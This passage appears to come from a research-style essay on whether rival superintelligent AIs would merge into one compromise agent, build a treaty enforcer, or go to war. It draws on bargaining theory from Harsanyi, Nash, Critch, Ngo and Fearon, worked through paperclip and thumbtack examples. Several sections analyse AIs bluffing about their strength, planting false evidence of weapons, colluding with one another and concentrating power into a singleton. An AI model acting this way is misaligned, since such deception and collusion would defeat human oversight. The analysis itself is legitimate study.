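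An AI has to weigh this saving against the risk that the merger goes wrong. Suppose the paperclip AI could get 97 paperclips a year by trading and 100 by merging, and that a faulty merger would produce an agent that makes no paperclips at all. Merging is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below 3%. The less the AI loses by trading, the more certain it has to be that the merger will work. AIs that are very good at bargaining and at monitoring one another would lose little by trading, and so would have less reason to merge than Dai's argument suggests.

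The decision is also irreversible. Two AIs that trade this year can merge next year, but the founders of a compromise agent have shut down and cannot undo a bad deal. The earlier argument that a long-lived AI can justify putting vast resources into a check therefore also supports a very long wait. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to run for a million years and values distant paperclips as much as present ones. Merging now carries a 2% risk of a fault, and further research would reduce it to 1%. While it waits, the AI gets 97 paperclips a year instead of the 98 it could expect from merging now. Once it merges after the research, it can expect 99. Waiting would give it a higher expected total as long as the research took less than half a million years.

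Such patience could be a mistake if the rival were dangerous. If trading meant a 1% chance of war every year, the paperclip AI could not expect peace to last anywhere near half a million years, and it might do better to accept the 2% risk at once. It would also have reason to hurry if other AIs were merging against it. Merging therefore makes more sense when peace between separate AIs is fragile than when trade is already working well.

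### Why merging might stop before one agent is left

In 2008, Dai saw that merging would stop at two blocs, because they would have no third party left to trust. This does not affect AIs that can use joint construction. For those that cannot, the problem might arise earlier, when three equally strong blocs remain. The third could referee a merger between the other two, but it would then face an agent twice its size, so it would have a good reason to report that the check had failed even if it had passed.

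Some AIs might also hold out for better terms. Suppose ten AIs each spend 10 units a year on defence, and none can safely disarm until all ten have merged. Once nine have joined, they would save 90 units a year by persuading the tenth, which could ask for most of that saving in return for joining. Each AI would therefore rather wait for the others to join first. An agreement with fixed terms that takes effect only when all ten have signed would remove the advantage of joining last, unless one of them thought it could reopen the terms by refusing to sign.

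Holding out is risky, though, because nine merged AIs with 90% of all resources could threaten the tenth instead of offering it resources to join. An AI that expected this would join early. Holding out is more attractive to an AI that is strong enough to defend itself, or so far away that conquering it would take more resources than the others would gain.

Economists have similarly asked why the whole economy isn't one firm if merging saves on the costs of trading. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making it on the market. Oliver Williamson later asked why a merged firm could not leave its divisions alone when they were doing well and step in only when that would help. Part of his answer was that head office cannot credibly promise to hold back, so division managers have less reason to work hard. In 1986 Sanford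 Grossman and Oliver Hart added an explanation based on ownership. Contracts never cover everything, and the owner of a factory decides what happens in the cases they leave out. A founder who sells the factory to a larger company loses that control and so has less reason to invest in improvements.

Williamson's explanation and Grossman and Hart's apply to people who want rewards of their own. The parts of a compromise agent would not want any, so if Dai is right about agency costs, neither explanation would limit an AI merger once it was complete. They could still matter before the merger, because each AI might build weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks if it expected its strength on the day of the merger to decide how much its goals counted. Coase's limit is more general, because it includes anything that makes a large organisation harder to run, such as slow communication or too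 much information for the centre to handle. It could stop an AI merger even if every part of the merged agent wanted the same thing.

### Competition among many AIs

Millidge gave a more biological account of how AIs might coexist in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. The talk was partly a response to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which warns that ruthless competition could destroy everything people value. In a world of AIs that copy themselves quickly, those that pursued only growth would outcompete those that spent any resources on other goals. Eventually the survivors might all be much the same.

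Millidge pointed out that plankton face extremely harsh competition in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single "uber-plankton" has replaced the rest. A species has limited energy, so it cannot be the best at everything, and its presence creates opportunities for others. As it becomes more common, other species also gain more by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compared this to politics, where people with little else in common may join forces to stop someone from taking over.

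On this view, competition can also produce cooperation, because groups that work together often beat individuals that do not. Millidge listed conditions that help cooperation, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings between agents that remember how others behaved. AIs might meet several of these conditions well, since they could have better memories than humans and might be able to watch one another more closely.

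Merging could end the competition that is supposed to sustain law, trade and treaties among AIs. Millidge raised this problem in the talk, noting that the usual assumptions of economics fail if agents can fuse. A large merged mind might grow until joining it was better for everyone than staying out. Millidge also suggested that a singleton is a fixed point, meaning that a world which reaches one is unlikely to leave it. Even slow merging could then eventually finish. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that all remaining AIs would merge permanently, the chance that they had merged would be about 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand.

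The talk also gave reasons why this might not happen. AIs might pool their resources for one project and then separate, much as slime mould cells can live apart, come together to reproduce, and disperse again. A very large mind would also think slowly, because signals cannot travel faster than light. To settle a star system several light-years away, it would have to send a successor that could act alone, and the successor's goals might drift. Parts of a merged mind might also start reproducing for their own benefit, a similar danger that Millidge called "mind cancer". If merged agents break apart often enough, the chance of a permanent singleton no longer keeps growing in the way the calculation assumes.

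The plankton example is weak because two plankton cannot inspect each other and agree to build a successor. Millidge's comparison with multicellular life is more useful. Single cells combined into animals and plants, but those animals and plants went on competing with one another. Similarly, trillions of small AIs could merge into a few enormous ones that still compete.

### Whether a treaty enforcer leaves the world plural

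Separate AIs that did not trust one another to keep a treaty could build an enforcer for it. It is unclear whether the world would still be multipolar, because an enforcer strong enough to be useful might itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

In the same talk, Millidge observed that there is a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody". Suppose ten AIs have 10 units of strength each, and each gives 2 units to an enforcer they build together. The enforcer then has 20 units and each AI has 8 left. If strengths add up, the enforcer can defeat any two AIs that break the treaty together, but three would have 24 units and could overthrow it. The enforcer is the strongest agent in the world, but it is not a singleton because it cannot prevent every threat to its supremacy.

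Each AI would have to give the enforcer more than half of its own strength to make the enforcer stronger than all the AIs together. Nobody could then overthrow it. If its job were to guard borders and prevent war, it would also control how territory was divided, as Bostrom expects a singleton to do. It would be a singleton even if it never told the AIs what to make. Consensus-1, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, appears to be an enforcer of this kind.

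The AIs under an enforcer would still have their own goals and property. The paperclip AI could spend its share on paperclips, or on something else if it changed its mind, which it could not do after a merger. But it would have given most of its strength to an agent it could never overrule. If that agent had a flaw, the paperclip AI could lose everything, just as it could in a faulty merger. A weaker enforcer would require less trust but also give less protection.

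Human law involves the same choice. Courts within a country can usually make people pay their debts because the government is stronger than anyone who appears in court. Countries have no such government above them, and they keep their own armies. Hanson's retirees would need law as reliable as the law inside a well-run country. If AIs wanted such law, they would probably have to create something close to a singleton to enforce it.

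## Whether a shared goal exists that every party would accept

Unlike AIs under a treaty enforcer, AIs that merge must agree on a goal, because the compromise agent will keep choosing between, for example, making paperclips and making thumbtacks long after the original AIs have shut down. The main mathematical argument for giving it a weighted sum of their goals was originally about people, and is more than fifty years older than the idea of merging AIs.

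### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi studied how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to a merger, his theorem assumes that the founders and the compromise agent all choose between gambles by expected utility, that they use the same probabilities, and that whenever every founder likes one option at least as much as another, the compromise agent does too.

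Harsanyi proved that an agent of this kind must maximise a weighted sum of its founders' utilities. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, gives the formula, which for two founders is U = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂. The weights a₁ and a₂ cannot be negative, and b is a constant that does not affect the agent's choices.

Mongin (1994) quotes a later remark by Harsanyi that the theorem's philosophical assumptions are "almost trivial". The last of the four looks harmless, since no founder would want an agent that overrides a unanimous wish. But *expected utility* is more demanding than it seems. An agent that follows it can never prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of the outcomes themselves. If it assigns one outcome a utility of 10 and the other 6, it must assign the toss 8.

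Philosophers also object that the numbers in a utility function describe what someone would choose and may have little to do with that person's well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument. It matters if the theorem is supposed to support a theory of ethics, but not for a paperclip AI, which wants paperclips whether or not they benefit it.

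The example of the two planets from the first section shows where the weights come from. Each plan open to the compromise agent is a point on a graph, with tonnes of paperclips along the bottom and tonnes of thumbtacks up the side. The outermost points are 12 tonnes of paperclips and no thumbtacks, 10 tonnes of each, and 12 tonnes of thumbtacks and no paperclips. The agent can also toss a weighted coin between plans, so the points in between are available as averages, and the edge of the region never curves inward. A ruler can therefore rest against the edge at any Pareto-optimal point without cutting into the region. The ruler's slope is a rate of exchange between paperclips and thumbtacks, and at that rate no plan scores higher than the one at that point. At 10 tonnes of each, the ruler can rest at any angle that gives paperclips between one sixth and five sixths of the weight.

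This argument works even if the AIs disagree about the odds, as long as each judges the plans by its own expectations. But the result is then a weighted sum of two expectations, each based on a different AI's beliefs. If the AIs share the same beliefs, this equals the expectation of a single weighted sum, so the merged agent can adopt 0.6 × (paperclips) + 0.4 × (thumbtacks) as its own goal without tracking which AI each part came from.

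### One exchange rate for every decision

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the parties want to build something with a utility function. It is enough that they will face many decisions together, can choose between plans at random, and do not want to miss any plan that would be better for everyone. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 LessWrong post, restates the result.

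In Armstrong's example, two people are about to divide a few euros, and one of them will also have the option of taking an aircraft carrier. They don't yet know who will have that option. If they wait to find out and then apply a standard formula for fair bargains, the person with the option gets only a 50% chance of the carrier, because the other person wants some euros. Each person therefore starts with a 25% chance of getting the carrier. If they agree in advance that whoever has the option takes the carrier, each starts with a 50% chance.

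In general, the merged agent should fix one exchange rate between the two utilities at the start and apply it to every decision. If every decision gives the highest possible total at that rate, so does the whole series. Any plan that both parties liked better would have a higher total, so no such plan exists.

One commenter under *A fungibility theorem* objected that nobody can find the right weights without bargaining first. If the parties already accept a bargaining formula, they could build an agent that applies it to each decision, without choosing weights. Each result would be Pareto-optimal when judged alone. But the exchange rate would change from one decision to the next, and as the aircraft carrier example shows, that can make the parties worse off, as judged before they know which decisions are coming.

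Using different exchange rates in different places is wasteful for the same reason. Suppose one branch of a merged agent could make two more thumbtacks by giving up a paperclip, while a distant branch could make four more. If the distant branch makes one paperclip fewer and the first makes one more, the agent gains two thumbtacks and has as many paperclips as before. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* likewise concludes that agents too far apart ever to communicate should all maximise the same weighted sum to get everything they can from cooperating.

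Armstrong's rule sometimes gives several options the same score. If two people with equal weights are splitting €10 and value each euro equally, every split has the same total score. Armstrong therefore added a *tie-breaker*, a method agreed in advance for choosing between tied options.

### What a weight of 0.4 means

Utility has no natural unit. A thumbtack AI would make the same choices whether it counted single thumbtacks or boxes of a thousand. In a weighted sum, though, switching from thumbtacks to boxes without changing the weight would make each thumbtack count a thousandth as much. The founders therefore have to agree on the units before a weight such as 0.4 has any meaning.

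If one AI wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, they can use a count of objects as a common unit. Giving paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 then means that the merged agent will give up a paperclip only for more than one and a half thumbtacks. If one AI wants paperclips and the other wants to prove theorems, they have no obvious unit in common. One solution is to score each AI's worst possible result as 0 and its best as 1. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, reports that researchers at the institute had looked for a single right method and found problems with all of them. This 0-to-1 method had the most good properties, but Armstrong still called it "a very silly one".

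Armstrong's example is a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. If each side's utility were scaled between its worst and best outcomes, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production could go to making leaves for the slug. Armstrong proposed instead dividing each side's utility by how much that side would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The slug would gain a galaxy and the republic only a leaf, so the slug's utility is divided by a far larger number and the republic's utility dominates the total.

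A commenter showed that this method goes wrong when the two sides are almost equal. Suppose Alice owns 51 units of some resource, Carol owns 49, and each wants as many units as possible. Alice could gain 49 units by controlling Carol, so each unit that goes to Alice scores 1/49. Carol could gain 51 by controlling Alice, so each unit that goes to Carol scores 1/51. The total score is therefore highest when Alice gets all 100 units. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a 2018 LessWrong post, compares several such scales and finds that under any of them a party can gain by misreporting its utility. Even after the founders find a way to measure their goals, they still have to bargain over the weights.

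### When one side gets nothing

Alice's total victory over Carol results more from adding utilities than from Armstrong's scale. In the handshake Alexander describes, the merged agent makes a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Suppose it has 100 units of metal, each enough for one paperclip or one thumbtack. If it adds the two utilities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the 60–40 mix scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. A hundred paperclips score 60, so the agent makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would get nothing even if its weight were 0.49.

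The founders could give both products equal weight and use a tie-breaker that picks the 60–40 mix. This works only while the two products cost exactly the same to make. If paperclips became 1% cheaper, the tie would disappear and the agent would stop making thumbtacks.

They could use a rule other than a weighted sum. One option is a fixed division of all materials, with 60% going to paperclips and 40% to thumbtacks. Another is a lottery that gives the whole supply to paperclips with 60% probability and to thumbtacks with 40% probability. A third is for the agent to make whatever mix maximizes the product (paperclips)^0.6 × (thumbtacks)^0.4.

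The table compares these rules in three situations, each with 100 units of material. In the first, a paperclip and a thumbtack each take one unit to make. The second uses the two ores from the earlier comparison of war, treaty and merger. In the third, one product turns out to need 100 units apiece, and when the founders merge, they think it equally likely to be either one. The figures are the expected numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, in that order.

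| Rule | Equal costs | Two ores | One product far more costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100 and 0 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Fixed division | 60 and 40 | 90 and 60 | 30 and 20 |
| Lottery | 60 and 40 | 90 and 60 | 30 and 20 |
| Multiplying | 60 and 40 | 100 and 100 | 30 and 20 |

Fixed division guarantees each founder a share, but the agent wastes good paperclip ore on thumbtacks and good thumbtack ore on paperclips. It also spends 40 units on less than half a thumbtack when thumbtacks take more resources to make. A lottery has the same expected results for founders that simply count their products, but one founder always ends up with nothing. The loser must also be unable to back out, and drawing lots failed as a substitute for war because losers could. The founders could prevent this by having the compromise agent hold the draw after they have handed everything over.

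Multiplying works well with the ores, but it can make the agent act against both founders' wishes. Suppose the agent can have 45 of each product for certain, or toss a coin for either 100 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. Founders that simply count their own product would both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 50. The agent scores the safe option at 45 and the toss at zero, because either result of the toss leaves it with none of one product. By Harsanyi's theorem, any single utility function that is not a weighted sum will lead to something like this.

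Multiplying leads to the same choices as adding the logarithms of the two quantities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so it is equivalent to a weighted sum for founders that are much more cautious. An AI whose utility was the logarithm of its output would choose 10 paperclips for certain over an even chance of 1 or 99. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong rejected a well-known bargaining formula partly because it multiplies utilities, which he thought "makes no intrinsic sense at all".

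The founders' goals determine how much trouble the all-paperclips result would cause. If each AI's utility were the square root of its output, a sum weighted 0.6 to 0.4 would lead to about 69 paperclips and 31 thumbtacks, because the first few thumbtacks would matter much more than the last few paperclips. Armstrong expected most realistic goals to have diminishing returns of this sort. The AIs with the simplest goals are therefore the most likely to have trouble with a weighted sum, and Dai's argument suggests they would also find it easiest to explain their goals to a partner.

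### When the founders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worked out what happens without that assumption. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

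If the robot cuts the cake in half, half is worth 20 to Alice and 20 to Bob. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan. Bob also expects 27, because he is 90% sure it will look green. Both prefer this plan to an even split.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights would never follow this plan. The colour doesn't affect how much Alice or Bob would enjoy a slice, so once the robot sees the cake, it has no reason to treat a red one differently from a green one. It cuts the cake in half if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the person with the larger weight. Critch proved that under any fixed weights, at least one of the two people expects to be worse off than under the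 plan that depends on colour.

Critch solves this by letting the weights change. The robot judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. After every observation, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what it observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot then scales these to add up to one, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

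The multiplication follows from the argument with the ruler. A Pareto-optimal plan gives the highest possible weighted sum of what Alice expects and what Bob expects. The outcome with a red cake has a weight of 90% in Alice's expectation and only 10% in Bob's, so when the cake is red, the robot should act as if Alice's weight were nine times Bob's. If the two had agreed about the odds, both weights would have changed by the same factor, which wouldn't affect the robot's choices, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been right.

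In effect, the robot settles a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither cares about the date until money depends on it.

Small disagreements about probabilities could matter a great deal in a merger meant to last millions of years. Suppose two AIs start with equal weights, and one thinks a certain kind of event happens 60% of the time while the other thinks 50%. If it happens in 60 of the first 100 trials, their weights will be about 0.88 and 0.12. If it continues at that rate for 1,000 trials, the AI that estimated 50% will have about two billionths of the total weight. An AI that had given a probability of zero to something that then happened would permanently lose all its weight. Each founder agrees to these terms because it expects its own weight to grow.

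Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. People often change their minds when they learn that someone disagrees with them, especially if that person has seen something they have not. Superintelligences could presumably exchange all their evidence before merging, so any remaining disagreement would have to come from their starting assumptions. If those were very similar, the weights would hardly change.

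The bet over the cake also looks foolish to outsiders. Whatever odds they gave on the cake's colour, they would expect Alice and Bob to get a combined 30 from the bet, compared with 40 from cutting the cake in half. Alice and Bob agree to bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. The founders of a compromise agent have to consent to the merger and can only judge it by their own beliefs, so their unanimous preference matters in practice even if one could reasonably argue that a preference of this kind deserves no respect.

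### Rational founders and irrational successors

Dai had noticed both problems in September 2008. In Dai's first example, a paperclip AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A staple AI has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or settle for half the universe each.

Suppose a merged agent would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and an 88% chance of reaching the staple target. If it maximised the plain sum of the two utilities, it would always try for paperclips. The staple AI could predict this, so it would refuse to merge. It might agree to an agent that tossed a coin to choose its target, which would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 44% chance. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer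 the coin toss to both options. In Dai's words, two "rational" AIs might be able to merge only into an "irrational" one.

The founders could choose weights that make the agent indifferent between the targets, so that it could decide by tossing a coin, but any news about which target was easier would end that indifference. It would be better to toss the coin first and then build an agent that wants only paperclips or only staples. That agent would be perfectly rational. Critch's model allows for this by letting a machine choose at random between complete plans before it acts. The founders would still need to ensure that neither could back out after seeing the result of the toss.

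Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each pays for an attempt and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a 45% chance. An attempt is then worth only 1.35, which is less than 2, so the agent doesn't try to open the safe. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

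This was a problem for Dai's original proposal, in which the compromise agent would combine its founders' probabilities as well as their utilities. Critch's approach can deal with it if each AI cares only about what it would get and keeps the contents if its own guess is right. The agent then judges each attempt by the beliefs of the AI that would gain from it. Each attempt is worth 2.7 to that AI and the alternative is worth 2, so the agent tries both combinations.

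Economists had already found that pooling beliefs and values separately would not help. Suppose a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from its members' values. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if such a group accepts any probability on which all its members agree, and never passes over an option that would be better for all of them, its beliefs must be identical to one member's. Mongin later proved related results for groups that follow standard decision theory and whose members differ in both beliefs and values.

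Critch's robot avoids the difficulty by keeping Alice's beliefs together with Alice's wishes, and Bob's with Bob's, instead of pooling beliefs and values separately. Critch shows that it behaves like an ordinary rational agent that believes a hidden coin toss decided both how the world works and what is worth wanting. Either Alice is right about the cake and only her wishes count, or Bob is right and only his do. As evidence comes in, the robot revises its view of which is true. In 2008 Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals and that AIs acting for groups might need a broader idea of rationality. On Critch's analysis, a standard theory can still describe such an agent, but only by mixing questions of fact with questions of value.

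In 2019 Dai suggested that AIs able to merge would adopt decision procedures that survive merging, meaning that two AIs that use such a procedure can merge into a third that also uses it. Researchers already look for procedures that an AI would keep if it could rewrite itself, and surviving a merger would be a similar test. Dai suspected that *updateless decision theory* might pass it. An agent that follows this theory uses its starting beliefs to choose a plan for everything it might observe, then sticks to that plan. A robot behaves in much the same way if it gives Alice the whole cake because of an agreement made before anyone saw the cake.

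Dai had not studied the idea closely, and both Dai and Critch left aside disagreements about logic and arithmetic. Two AIs with exactly the same evidence about the world might still disagree about whether an enormous number is prime, because neither has had time to do the calculation that would settle it. Critch's formula treats all disagreements as being about what a machine will observe, so it would need extending to cover this kind.

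### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a group of agents should turn itself into a single utility maximiser. *Coalitional agency* starts from an earlier argument that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become simpler and more systematic. AIs' efforts to protect the goals they already have might prevent this. In later work, Ngo describes an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate.

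Ngo also uses a cake to argue against the weighted sum. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, their merged agent gives everything to Alice, gives everything to Bob, or does not care who gets it. In the last case, a tiny incentive could persuade it to give all of Alice's cake to Bob. Nothing in the agent looks after Alice's interests and Bob's separately. Alice and Bob might want it to value fairness between them, but they cannot add fairness to a weighted sum of their two utilities.

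Ngo suggests that the parties should agree on a way of making decisions instead of a goal. The method should be *incentive-compatible*, which means that each party does best by following it honestly. A familiar example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The cutter can guarantee themselves half by their own standards, without knowing what the other person likes. Such a method can also handle decisions that nobody foresaw. Critch's robot needs a plan for every possible observation, which founders could not write if they expected new kinds of problems.

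In Ngo's rough design for a whole mind, a prediction market sets the agent's beliefs, and members that predict well gain influence. Members also bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and they vote on what the agent should value. Ngo sees Critch's changing weights as a sign that rational agents might arrive at something like the prediction market on their own.

For the vote, Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A paperclip faction with 60% of the votes and a thumbtack faction with 40% could each vote to make only its own product on both planets. The expected output would then be 7.2 tonnes of paperclips and 4.8 tonnes of thumbtacks. Both factions would do better by switching their votes to the plan that makes 10 tonnes of each. But Ngo admits that a faction could start with an extreme demand to win concessions.

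Critics replied that the weighted sum is less rigid than Ngo suggests. An agent that does not care who gets the cake could give it to whoever is cheaper to supply. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one, both can expect more cake than from an even split. Another reader pointed out that two AIs would want a Pareto-optimal merger, and that a weighted sum, with a coin toss where the Pareto frontier is flat, can reach any Pareto-optimal result. Ngo answered that such deals encourage the parties to lie about their costs while bargaining and to back out once they see they have lost. An outsider could also offer the agent slightly cheaper cake on condition that Alice eats it.

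Once a merger is complete, the founders no longer exist, so none of them can back out. But they could have lied beforehand, and an outsider could still influence the merged agent by changing its incentives.

A coalition of the kind Ngo describes would also lose part of what made merging attractive to Dai. Its factions would still have their own interests, so they would have to monitor one another, as the managers and owners of a human firm do. Rival AIs might accept a coalition more easily, since none of them would have to trust one formula with the whole future. But the factions would still spend effort bargaining inside the new agent, and if they could ever leave with their share of its resources, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a treaty.

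## Whether rivals could agree on whose goals count for how much

Two AIs that would rather merge than fight have to choose a deal (bargaining) and then make sure that both keep it (enforcement). If they settle on a weighted sum of their goals, they still have to bargain over the weights, and each wants more weight on its own goal. They might fail to agree on a deal even if they knew that any deal would hold.

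### Two formulas for a fair bargain

Economists have formulas for choosing among the deals that would make both parties better off. Two of the best known measure gains from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed finding the most each party could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point, then choosing the best deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum. Under either rule, the chosen deal is the same whether a thumbtack AI counts single thumbtacks or boxes of a thousand.

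The two rules can lead to different weights. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI own two ores, and a war would leave both with nothing. The first ore can make 75 paperclips but no thumbtacks. The second can make 25 paperclips, 100 thumbtacks, or a mixture. Each AI could therefore get at most 100 of its own product.

| Rule | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Weight on paperclips that leads to this result |
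|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75 | 100 | Anything between 0 and 0.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 80 | 80 | Exactly 0.8, with a tie-breaker |

Under Nash's rule, all of the second ore goes to thumbtacks, because 75 × 100 = 7,500 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each AI 80% of its maximum by using a fifth of the second ore for paperclips. The thumbtack AI can complain that it loses 20 thumbtacks so that its rival gains five paperclips. The paperclip AI can answer that Nash's rule gives the thumbtack AI its full maximum.

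In simpler cases the rules agree. In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, the paperclip AI could expect 48 units from fighting and the thumbtack AI 32, so peace saves 20. If each AI just wants as many units as possible, both rules split the saving equally, which gives them 58 and 42. Alexander's handshake would give them 60 and 40. The thumbtack AI could reject the handshake as unfair and cite two respected theories in support.

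### Why rational rivals might fight

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives essentially two reasons why rational states sometimes fight even though war leaves them less to divide. One is that states have private information about their own strength and determination, and have reasons to misrepresent it. The other is an enforcement problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

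Suppose the AIs are competing for 100 units and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 units from war, and no division of the 100 units can give both that much.

War can also happen when neither AI is overconfident. Suppose the thumbtack AI knows whether its chance of winning is 40% or 70%, while the paperclip AI thinks the two are equally likely. A weak thumbtack AI expects 40 − 10 = 30 units from war, and a strong one expects 70 − 10 = 60. The paperclip AI makes one offer, which the thumbtack AI will accept if it is at least as good as fighting.

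| Offer to the thumbtack AI | Paperclip AI's result if its rival is weak | Paperclip AI's result if its rival is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 units | 70 | 20, after a war | 45 |

The paperclip AI could guarantee peace by offering 60 units, but it expects to do better by offering 30, even though that leads to war half the time. It would make the lower offer unless it thought its rival was more than 60% likely to be strong. In a merger, the offer would be a share of the compromise agent's resources, and the same calculation would apply.

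A strong thumbtack AI can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak one would make the same announcement to get 60 units instead of 30. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) derives a general version of this result for political leaders, showing that strong and weak leaders must do equally well in any bargaining procedure that always keeps the peace. Here, always keeping the peace means giving a weak thumbtack AI twice what it could expect from fighting.

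How often rival AIs would face this problem depends on how well they could judge one another. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives several reasons why people and AIs might disagree about who would win a war between them. There would be no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. AIs can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and this uncertainty makes it easier to bluff. Two AIs would face the same difficulties in predicting a war between them, though AIs might be much better than people at studying each other.

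### Whether AIs could share their secrets

A common reply is that superintelligences would show each other the facts. In the example, a strong thumbtack AI could prove its strength and be offered 60 units. An AI that offered no proof would reveal that it was weak, and would be offered 30. Economists call this *unravelling*, because each party that proves its strength makes silence stronger evidence of weakness in the rest. War would never happen, and the paperclip AI would get 55 units on average.

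A strong thumbtack AI would get 60 units by proving its strength and could expect 60 from fighting, so even a small loss from disclosure would deter it. The paperclip AI could solve this by promising 65 units to a rival that proved it was strong. That would leave the paperclip AI with 35, which is more than the 20 it could expect from war.

The promise would not be enough if the proof gave away something more valuable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival doesn't know which, and won't launch a surprise attack on a guess because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors who came to measure the country's army would also find the weak point, so the country refuses inspection even when its army is strong. If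 the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war. An AI would have a similar problem if its advantage were a flaw in its rival's defences that the rival didn't know about, since the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each party uses a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. The program discloses its owner's secrets only if the other program will disclose in return and then carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, it keeps the secrets and punishes the other party. An AI with a weak point could therefore choose to prove its strength only to a rival whose program ruled out attacking that weak point.

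DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can sustain any feasible deal that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it, including deals that waste nothing. But the programs could wait for each other forever, each simulating the other to see whether it will disclose. The proposed solution is for a program to occasionally cooperate without finishing its checks, which makes it slightly exploitable. If it did this 1% of the time, a cheat could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

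The conditions are demanding because each AI must be able to prove facts about itself in a way it couldn't fake, and must show that the program on display really controls its behaviour. It must do this without letting a rival read its secrets from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what their owners had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

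The AIs' commitments would also have to be compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical, and that the parties may implement commitments in incompatible ways. In 2023 no AI system or human institution had the transparency and ability to commit that DiGiovanni and Clifton's method requires.

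Joint construction offers another way to protect a secret. The founders could instruct the compromise agent to examine their secrets after they had handed everything over, work out who would have won a war, and weight their goals accordingly. By then, no rival would be left to exploit a weakness the secrets revealed. But each founder would have to give up all its resources before knowing how much its goals would count, and trust the agent's judgment of who would have won. Each founder would also have a reason to plant evidence of weapons it didn't have.

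Even if the AIs could safely share every fact, they would still have to choose a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers an enormous range of deals and does not determine which one they would choose.

### Rewards for being dangerous

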